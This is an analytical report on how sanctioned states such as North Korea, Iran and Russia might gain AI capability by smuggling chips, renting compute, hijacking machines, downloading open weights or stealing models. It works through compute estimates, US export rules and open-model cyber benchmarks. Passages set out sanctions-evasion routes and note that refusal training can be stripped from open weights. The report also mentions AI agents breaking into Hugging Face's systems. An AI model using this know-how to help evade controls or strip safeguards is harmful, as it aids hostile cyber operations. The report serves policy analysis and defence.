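# How a sanctioned state would get AI capability: hijacked compute compared with smuggling, renting, open weights and weight theft

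## The five routes and the states that might use them

Advanced AI systems run on specialised processors, and American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best of these. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy them. The three sanctioned states to consider are North Korea, Iran and Russia, which face some of the tightest restrictions. Each is subject to controls on AI chips as well as much broader embargoes, and none can lawfully buy the best chips or most Western cloud services.

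They can still get AI capability by smuggling chips, renting them through intermediaries, downloading models that developers give away, stealing or copying models that developers keep private, or breaking into other people's computers and using the processors there. Which route would one of these governments take if it wanted, say, a model that drafts convincing phishing messages, one that sorts intercepted documents, or a frontier model of its own?

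### Compute and models

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input (a question, an image, a block of code) into an output. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without asking its developer. Training produces the weights from scratch. The developer feeds in enormous quantities of data and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch, which for the largest models takes weeks or months on thousands of chips working together. Fine-tuning adjusts finished weights on a smaller set of examples to make a general model better at one job. Inference is running the model each time someone gives it an input. The amount of computing these jobs need can differ by factors of thousands or more, so an analyst has to specify which capability a state wants before asking how it would get it.

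The chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which perform many multiplications at once. Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 belong to three successive generations. One GPU working for one hour is a GPU-hour, so 1,000 GPU-hours could be a hundred chips running for ten hours or ten chips running for a hundred. Because a B200 does far more in an hour than an A100, analysts convert mixed collections of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The research group Epoch AI converts them by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip performs per second, and its *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 400 A100s as 126 H100-equivalents. These totals can mislead, because chips scattered over four continents count the same as chips in one hall but cannot do the same work. A large training run needs its processors close together, with fast links between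 them.

Smuggling, renting and hijacking supply compute. In smuggling, a seller ships physical chips to a customer that looks acceptable, often a front company (a firm that hides the real buyer), which then passes them on. The trade calls this diversion. In renting, the chips stay in a data centre in a third country, and the state buys time on them through an intermediary to get past the operator's customer checks. In hijacking, the state's hackers break into a company's or university's machines and run their own jobs there. Criminals have long done a version of this, called cryptojacking, in which they use the stolen processor time to mine cryptocurrency.

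The other two routes supply a trained model. A state can download an open-weight model because its developer has published the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access, so a state that wants the model must either steal the weights or use distillation, which means asking the model a very large number of questions and training another model on its answers.

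A state usually needs one route to a model's weights and another to the chips that run them. If it has only chips, it must train a model from scratch. The realistic choices are therefore pairs, such as downloaded weights on smuggled chips or stolen weights on hijacked ones. News that a sanctioned state "has" a powerful open model means little until one knows how many people the state can serve with it. Hosted access is the exception. A customer who pays through an intermediary for a model on its developer's servers gets the model and the compute together, and so does a thief who uses someone else's account or key, which is called stolen model access. Both lose access when the developer closes the account.

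### The law in late 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American export rules. On 7 October 2022 it released controls on advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them, and a year later it tightened them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The stated target was China's military modernisation, but the rules also cover other countries. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a "Country Group D:5" state, wherever the company itself operates. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May 2026. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists the countries in Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China, North Korea, Iran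 and Russia.

For the three sanctioned states, these chip rules come on top of broader restrictions. According to BIS's *North Korea export controls*, exporters need a licence to send North Korea anything covered by the US export regulations except basic food and medicine. The Treasury Department runs what BIS describes as a comprehensive trade and investment embargo against Iran. The restrictions on Russia are newer and less strict. BIS imposed chip controls right after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and a lawyer quoted in Fortune by Gerut (2026), *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes most chip sales to Russia as prohibited or dependent on a licence that officials often refuse. The contents list of BIS's *15 CFR Part 746* still showed a section for each of the three countries in August 2026.

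Renting was the large gap in the controls, which applied to shipments of hardware and left remote use mostly alone. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that companies from restricted countries could therefore buy time on advanced chips in data centres abroad. BIS narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. That is about 750 H100s, by a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running continuously for 30 days, 750 chips provide 540,000 GPU-hours. A tenant below the threshold does not trigger the new rule,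 though the older embargoes still apply to it.

To limit evasion, the rule adds together data centres that share workloads and covers access through an intermediary. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need one too, because BIS considers diversion unusually likely there. Exporters must also obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre cannot or will not supply them, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

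Some controls have loosened. In January 2026 BIS (2026) began allowing case-by-case licences for some advanced chips bound for China. Applicants must list any remote users in certain countries, including Iran, North Korea and Russia, which suggests that officials had considered that third parties might use lawfully sold chips. The November rule also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this removed a control on the export of model weights. That control was written to cover only certain advanced closed models, according to the summary of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, so it never applied to open weights.

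A further measure would extend BIS's restrictions on listed companies to unlisted foreign firms in which they own 50% or more. BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The measure should catch subsidiaries that declare their owners, but front companies exist to hide theirs, so it will probably do less against a state's procurement agents than against ordinary corporate groups.

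Export rules of this kind depend on suppliers checking their customers. Smuggling and renting both involve a supplier, so each new duty to check makes them somewhat harder. Downloading published weights may involve no check. Computer-crime law forbids hijacking, but hijackers take compute from a victim without going through a supplier, so no exporter or data-centre operator has the chance to refuse them.

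### Four measures for comparing routes

Headline prices mislead here, because the routes differ in how much useful work they give for the money. The better figure is the cost per delivered GPU-hour, where delivered hours are what remains after throttling, interruption and loss of access. If a state spends C on an operation, holds N chips for T hours and gets useful work from a fraction u of that time, each delivered hour costs

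C / (N × T × u).

In an invented case, intruders hold 200 GPUs for 30 days, or 144,000 GPU-hours on paper. To stay unnoticed, they run only when the owner's jobs are idle, which is a third of the time, and they lose a quarter of those hours to restarts. That leaves 36,000 usable GPU-hours, a quarter of the total, so u is 0.25. If wages and tools for the operation came to $90,000, the hijacked compute cost $2.50 per usable GPU-hour.

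Scale is how much a route can supply at one time. Training also depends on whether the chips can work together. A route that can supply 50 GPUs cheaply may be unable to supply 5,000 at any price.

The chance of being caught is harder to estimate, partly because "caught" can mean that an operation is discovered or that it is stopped. Epoch AI points out that discovery is easier, since the arrest of a repeat smuggler exposes earlier shipments that got through. Nobody knows the actual rate. In its model of smuggling into China, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent (a note to the same report gives 10 to 60). It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable given the missing data, but the figure is still an assumption. The consequences of exposure vary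 too. A government already under heavy sanctions has less to fear from another one, and mainly loses the route itself, such as the money paid for a seized shipment, a broker, an account or a foothold in somebody's network.

Reliability is the likelihood that the compute will still be available and working when the job needs it. Smuggled chips do well once they have arrived, although Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. A state can lose access to rented chips when the operator reviews its customers, and to hijacked chips when an administrator notices the load. This matters less for inference in small batches, which can stop and resume elsewhere, than for a two-month training run, which may never finish if it keeps losing its machines.

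Scale, detection and reliability apply to the two model routes with little change, if scale is taken to mean the strength of the model a state can obtain. Cost needs an adjustment, because these routes provide a file of weights instead of GPU-hours. The state saves the expense of training the model, which somebody else has already paid.

### Evidence from China

Most of what is known about evasion of AI chip controls concerns China, which is not one of the three sanctioned states. One reason is volume, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s reached China illicitly by the end of 2025. Another is enforcement. "The top priority for enforcement is anything with a China nexus," a defence lawyer at the firm K&L Gates told Gerut, so indictments, the richest source on methods, also skew towards China.

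The Chinese market is also unusually visible. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and journalists can call them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 in 2024. Epoch AI could therefore estimate the flow of smuggled chips both from those that left legitimate supply chains and from those on sale in China. It assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, and it acknowledges that reporters have a harder time seeing schemes that end users arrange privately. A North Korean or Iranian agency buying for its own use would be running such a scheme, so a scarcity of reports of AI chips arriving in Pyongyang or Tehran would be weak evidence that none have.

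Smuggling methods that work for one sanctioned state would probably work for another, because the hardware and the compliance checks a front company has to pass are the same. A lawyer at K&L Gates describes the same pattern for Russia as for China, in which goods leave the United States for Turkey, the United Arab Emirates or the Maldives and are then sent on.

Chinese quantities and prices are a poor guide to what the three states could buy and what they would pay. Chinese demand comes from a large technology industry that places repeat orders and has data centres ready for the hardware. A poorer buyer places smaller orders, has fewer brokers willing to deal with it, and cannot buy replacements on an open market at home. Chinese volumes are therefore best read as an upper limit on what any of the three could obtain by the same means, and Chinese black-market prices as close to the minimum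 they would pay. Their purchases could be easier or harder to detect than Chinese ones, since a small order is easier to hide than a thousand servers, but an isolated buyer may have to use the same few agents repeatedly.

China's mix of routes is also a poor guide to what North Korea or Iran would use. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres overseas and 7 percent from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Until the November rule, Chinese firms could do much of that renting under their own names. A North Korean or Iranian customer had to hide its identity from the start, so its balance between renting and the covert routes should be different.

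China may matter more as a supplier than as an example to follow. Its dealers sell openly, and an agent for one of the three states could try to buy from them. Gerut reports that a US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that American technology often reaches Russian weapons through Chinese smuggling networks. But much of that traffic is cheap commodity chips, of which nearly a trillion are sold worldwide each year. AI servers are scarcer, far more expensive and more closely watched, so a network that can smuggle microcontrollers in bulk may not be able to get them.

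## How much compute a given capability needs

A state needs a few chips to run a trained model and tens of thousands to train a frontier model. A short calculation gives the number for jobs in between.

### From model size to GPU-hours

Training a language model takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations. N is the number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes text. The 6 has two parts. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction, and then about four more to work out how the weights should change. Inference needs only the prediction, so it takes about 2 × N operations per token.

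An H100 can do at most about 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations per second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 percent of the maximum is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. One GPU-hour then yields

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Putting the larger number into the formula would overstate the training compute by a factor of about 18.

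We can also check the conversion against DeepSeek-V3. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the model's training compute as 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which comes to 2.3 million GPU-hours at the rate above. DeepSeek's own figure, quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), is 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The estimate is about a sixth too low, which is close enough for choosing between routes.

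### Three jobs

Job A is running one large open-weight model on an eight-GPU server for a year, which takes about 70,000 GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes tests of a 284-billion-parameter open model on a server with four AMD MI250 accelerators, which are older than the H100. With 64 users at once, the server generated about 1,330 tokens per second. At that rate it would produce 42 billion tokens in a year, or 84 million messages of 500 tokens each. On long inputs it processed about 10,000 tokens per second, enough for about 54,000 documents of 16,000 tokens every day. These are benchmark rates, and a server doing both at once would be slower at each. Still, an agency may need only one or two servers to draft phishing messages or sort intercepts.

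Job B is fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens. The formula gives 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 300 GPU-hours, which sixteen H100s would finish in under a day. Eight would be fast enough but wouldn't have enough memory, because training stores several numbers for every weight. In Rahman's model, sixteen H100s with 80 GB each can train at most 91 billion parameters, which works out to 14 GB per billion. At that ratio job B needs about 980 GB, and an eight-GPU H100 server has 640 GB. The state would need a second server, or a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

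A billion tokens is a modest amount of text. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used 14.8 billion to turn their 72-billion-parameter model into a chat assistant (*Covenant-72B*, 2026). The formula gives about 4,500 GPU-hours for that training, fifteen times as many as job B. Eight GPUs could still do it in a little over three weeks.

Job C is training a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. This was the largest estimate Epoch AI had published as of September 2025, and its website still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Job C takes about 350 million GPU-hours, or 40,000 H100s for a year. Epoch AI's separate estimate, based on what is known about xAI's hardware, is 246 million H100-hours. The two figures imply different amounts of useful work per chip, but a state that could not manage 350 million GPU-hours could not manage 246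 million either. Job C is probably on the low side for a frontier model in late 2026, since Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Some models take far more compute than fine-tuning but far less than Grok 4. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one, V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 6.8 million GPU-hours, for the main stage of training. Later stages and failed experiments would add to that. About 750 H100s, the November export rule's threshold for remote access, would supply nearly enough compute for the main stage in a year of continuous running.

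The table compares the jobs. Its power figures are calculated at 1.26 kilowatts per H100, based on Epoch AI's estimate that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours.

| Job | Operations | GPU-hours | H100s and time | Steady power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: run an open model for a year | depends on use | 70,000 | 8 for a year | 10 kW |
| B: fine-tune 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 300 | 16 for 18 hours | 20 kW |
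| Train DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 million (DeepSeek's figure) | 320 for a year | 0.4 MW |
| Train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, main stage | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 million | 780 for a year | 1 MW |
| C: train at the scale of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | 40,000 for a year | 50 MW |

### Why large training runs need fast links and steady machines

Inference is easy to split across separate servers. A state with twenty servers in twenty countries can send each request to whichever server is free, and losing one server cuts the state's capacity by only a twentieth. Small fine-tuning jobs fit on one or two servers and, if interrupted, can resume elsewhere from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the work so far.

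In a large training run, thousands of chips work on a single set of weights. Each group of chips processes different text and calculates how the weights should change. Before the next step, all the groups have to combine their changes, which amount to roughly as much data as the model itself. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second and servers in the same data centre exchange tens of gigabytes. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits per second, hundreds of times less than the links between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that if sites trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 by the ordinary method over connections with 60 megabits per second of upload, each update would take about eight days and the full run about 5,000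 years.

Distance alone does not rule out training a model across separate sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. But those sites would be enormous data centres linked by dedicated fibre, and a sanctioned state's scattered machines would lack both that scale and those connections.

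Interruptions are the other difficulty, because one failed chip can stall the whole run. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta could cope because it controlled the cluster, so it could swap in spare machines and restart automatically from the last checkpoint. Its chips were also very dependable. Its figures imply that each chip caused an interruption about once every six years on average. If hijacked GPUs each dropped out once a month, as owners rebooted or cleaned their machines, a run on 1,000 of them would stop every 44 minutes on average.

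Better software can reduce the work lost when chips fail. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, reports simulations of 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year. When all the chips had to work in step and one failure stopped them all, they spent only 18 percent of their time on useful work. Dividing them into sixteen groups that could keep running when others stopped raised this to 86 percent. However, the simulated chips came back after a failure, while a hijacker may never regain a lost machine.

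### Training across the internet

Researchers have found ways to train models over ordinary internet connections. Usually each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the other sites a heavily compressed summary of what changed. This greatly reduces traffic but makes the model somewhat worse, because the copies diverge between exchanges.

The largest model from such a run is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin and colleagues trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200s, over links limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. They alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging results, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre in 2023 on nearly twice as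 much text. But the run used about a thousandth of the compute in job C, and each participant supplied a server full of the chips that a sanctioned state finds hardest to buy.

Avraham and colleagues, at the company Pluralis Research, used weaker hardware, mostly consumer graphics cards that volunteers connected from wherever they were. Between May and June 2026 they trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, 330 volunteer machines took part, about 60 at any one time; machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The median download speed was 703 megabits per second. The network processed 63 percent as many tokens as a centralised H100 cluster with the same rated computing power would have.

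The Pluralis run is the closest published parallel to training on hijacked machines, and it is discouraging for a hijacker in two ways. Volunteers' machines came and went, but Pluralis kept more than 40 of its own machines in the run throughout, and only those handled the first and last parts of the model. The whole run also used only 3.08 × 10²² operations by Pluralis's measurement, or about 22,000 H100 GPU-hours at the rate above. A single server with eight H100s could supply that in under four months.

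Adding sites makes the quality problem worse. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and that a naive projection to 10,000 sites gives a factor of 6. In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) have each machine exchange small parts of the model with more of its peers, which limits the loss of quality as copies are added but does not remove it.

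Rahman simulated how far the approach could go if a developer hid its chips in small sites with 100-megabit connections. Seven sites with 16 GH200s each (an H100-class GPU with more memory) could match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in about two years, though spreading the chips across sites would waste 40 percent of the work. Matching Llama 3.1 405B, which took about eleven times as much compute, would require 625 sites with 50 A100s each and waste 85 percent. The smaller case looks plausible for a state that owns its chips. The larger one extrapolates far beyond the underlying experiments, which used no more than 16 copies of a model, and Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. Both cases assume that the developer keeps its machines for the whole run.

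Some forms of fine-tuning are easier to spread across distant machines. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from its scored answers. Producing the answers is inference, so distant machines can do it and send back only text. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes in this way to adapt a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. A state could keep a small, reliable cluster for the updates and use whatever other machines it could get to generate answers.

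### Where assessments go wrong

Suppose a state has 1,000 H100s. In one hall with proper networking, they could complete the main stage of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training in a little over nine months. Spread across 125 servers on other people's networks, they could serve an open model to about 8,000 users at once at the benchmark rate above, but training V4-Pro on them would require a training run over the internet twenty times the size of Covenant-72B.

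Chips can be fast enough for a job but have too little memory to run it. Even at four bits per parameter, V4-Pro's weights take up about 800 GB, so they do not fit on an eight-GPU H100 server. They would fit on eight chips with 192 GB each, the figure Rahman gives for Nvidia's GB200. A state using 24 GB consumer cards would need 34 of them for the weights alone, and links fast enough for the cards to work as one machine.

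Electricity supply matters mainly for the largest jobs. A server that draws 10 kilowatts can go almost anywhere. Job C needs about 50 megawatts day and night for a year, and Rahman considers frontier-scale data centres impossible to hide from satellites and monitoring of the power grid. Anyone who claims that one of the three states is secretly training such a model at home should therefore identify a possible building and its source of electricity.

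A sanctioned state may not want a frontier model. Assuming that every state does may be the most serious mistake, because an analyst would then look for 40,000 chips, find none, and conclude that the controls are working. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes the related point that legal limits on large training runs protect nobody if models below the limit are already dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so a state that wants help with hacking can get most of it from job A. Job C makes sense only for a government that wants something better than any model it can download. A government that only wants to avoid depending on a foreign model could train its own on the scale of V4-Pro, with about a fiftieth of the compute.

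## Downloading open-weight models

A sanctioned state that wants a strong model can start by downloading one, which costs almost nothing and is very hard to prevent. Every other route should therefore be judged by what it adds to openly available models.

### Getting the file

The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2*, the model carries the MIT licence "with no regional limits", which permits almost any use. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, let anyone download the 8-bit version without applying for access. DEV.co's *GLM-5.2-FP8* lists 1.9 million downloads in 30 days.

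The operator of a hosting site can see the internet address behind each download, and the account if the user has logged in. But the address may belong to a rented server or a go-between in another country, and one download among 1.9 million looks like the rest. A state can also avoid Hugging Face. Z.ai's instructions, reposted in *GLM-5* (2026), link to a second copy on the Chinese site ModelScope. Other people also republish the files. *GLM-5-FP8* is a copy of an earlier version on a separate code-hosting site, and *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8* is a third-party compressed version. Hugging Face has no record of who downloads from other sites.

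A state needs to download that model only once. The 8-bit weights take up about 743 GB, so they would download in about 17 hours on a 100-megabit connection and fit on an ordinary hard drive that a traveller could carry. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that users can run such copies privately, where nobody can monitor them, and that a developer cannot take back a published model. An analyst should assume that all three states have every open model they want, and look for the chips instead.

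### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that the best open model trails the world's best model by an average of four months in general capability, measured with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average gap was slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

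This test is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 percent of resampled comparisons. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Six months therefore seems the better working figure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) arrived at the same figure by a different method. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 is about level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

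The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that outside hosting companies may serve a degraded version of an open model, which would exaggerate the gap. CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2's weights itself. The model scored 98.6 percent on a public set of competition maths problems, against 97.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but it scored 41.7 against 60.7 on CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

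In July 2026, UK AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by four to seven months on cyber work, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The lag was longer in a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did not match even a weaker model released seven months before it.

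UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks had no defenders. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. It warns that the figures do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

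The next strong open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had not caught up with the best closed models at cyberattacks by July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The strongest closed models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none into such attacks. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

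The newest estimate is the cyber lag of six to seven months mentioned earlier, which dates from October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* identifies Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the open model it is based on. The lag is longer than the four months UK AISI found on short tasks, but the two estimates used different tests, so the difference is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

A lag measured on release day also grows until the next release. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks when it appeared. A state still using it when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August would have been more than six months behind. A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the best closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a commercial index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model already had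 60.

### The hardware to run one

GLM-5.2 has about 743 billion parameters, of which it uses 39 billion for each token. All 743 billion have to sit in GPU memory, because any of them may be needed for the next token. At full precision each takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights alone come to 1,486 GB. Developers can round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits to save space. vLLM's *GLM-5.2*, a guide from an open-source project for running models, gives the minimum memory for three versions, and each is about 1.2 times the size of the weights:

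memory in GB ≈ 1.2 × billions of parameters × bytes per parameter.

The table turns those minimums into standard eight-GPU servers. An H200 is an H100 with more memory.

| Version of GLM-5.2 | Minimum GPU memory | H100 servers (640 GB each) | H200 servers (1,128 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, full precision | 1,786 GB | 3 | 2 |
| 8-bit | 893 GB | 2 | 1 |
| Mostly 4-bit | 558 GB | 1 | 1 |

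The bottom row counts memory only. NVIDIA's 4-bit version runs only on newer chips such as the B200, so a state with H100s would need a version like *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8*, which its maker built for the H100's generation. Long documents need more memory than these minimums, and vLLM recommends eight B200s for the model's maximum input of a million tokens.

The 8-bit version is the sensible choice for most users. CAISI used it because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. With it, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. CAISI did not repeat this check at 4 bits, where the loss of quality could be larger.

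A state does not need Nvidia's best chips either. The 8-bit version also fits on eight H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and vLLM reports more than 70 tokens per second for a single request on that hardware. Z.ai's instructions also cover Huawei's Ascend chips. A state with only consumer graphics cards would have to use smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such models match the frontier within a year or less.

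Later models may need the same hardware or more. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), so a server that runs GLM-5.2 should also run GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Forkast, 2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would need 1,680 GB of memory by the formula, which would take three H100 servers.

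### What else a download leaves unsolved

Adapting a model takes more hardware and skill than running it. Fine-tuning all of GLM-5.2 on a billion tokens would take only about 170 GPU-hours by the earlier formula. But it would need about 10,400 GB of memory, or 17 H100 servers, at the 14 GB per billion parameters implied by Rahman's model. A state with one or two servers would have to train a small set of added weights instead, or leave the model unchanged and work on the instructions and software tools around it. Small changes to these can affect results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's maths scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

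Safeguards are a much smaller obstacle. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). UK AISI also says that people who have the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse.

The best evidence that an organisation can do serious security work privately with an open-weight model comes from Hugging Face. After AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how they switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and worked out the order of events and which passwords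 and keys the intruders had touched. This took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the data left the company during the analysis.

An intelligence agency sorting stolen documents also has a mass of sensitive text that it does not want a foreign provider to read. The Hugging Face case is limited evidence because the company was judging its own work and published no error rate, and few organisations know more about running open models. Reading logs is also easier than breaking into a defended network.

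The supply of new open-weight models is less secure than the supply of old ones, because developers can delay or withhold new releases. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but held back the weights for safety testing with outside security partners. Z.ai published them on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Epoch AI's list shows that Alibaba published the weights of one Qwen model in July 2025 but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, only as a hosted service. Meta, which published the weights of Llama 2, withheld those of Muse Spark in April 2026. Z.ai is now a listed company, valued at about $65 billion in July on 2025 revenue of $105 million, and its shareholders may eventually question why it gives away its main product. If every developer stopped publishing weights, a sanctioned state would keep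 the models it already has but fall further behind each month.

### Do open weights make the other routes unnecessary?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) makes a good case that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. If a state can download models this capable for free, it has little reason to steal a closed one.

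The lag figures allow a rough test. Suppose open models match a closed model L months after its release, and thieves have their stolen copy running m months after its release. Their advantage lasts

L − m months.

If open-weight models match a closed model six months after its release, and the state steals that model three months after release, the state gets a three-month advantage and then has to steal again. If the theft takes longer than six months, the state could have downloaded an equivalent model instead. Stealing a model two months before its release would give an eight-month advantage. This argument is weakest for a model that makes an unusual jump in capability, since nobody knows how long open developers will take to match it. For most other targets, open weights greatly reduce the value of theft.

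Open weights do not replace the routes that supply compute, because the state still needs a server or two to run them. They may even make a small batch of smuggled or hijacked GPUs more attractive, because the state now has a good model to run on them.

The opposing view is that a few months matter a great deal in cyber operations. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. By that reasoning, a state that waits for open models will find many of the easy weaknesses already fixed. The Kimi K3 results support this view for difficult targets, where the best closed models succeeded about half the time and the open model never did.

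But defenders have to use the time. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI says that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, is more hopeful because a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions of others, though that depends on other organisations installing it.

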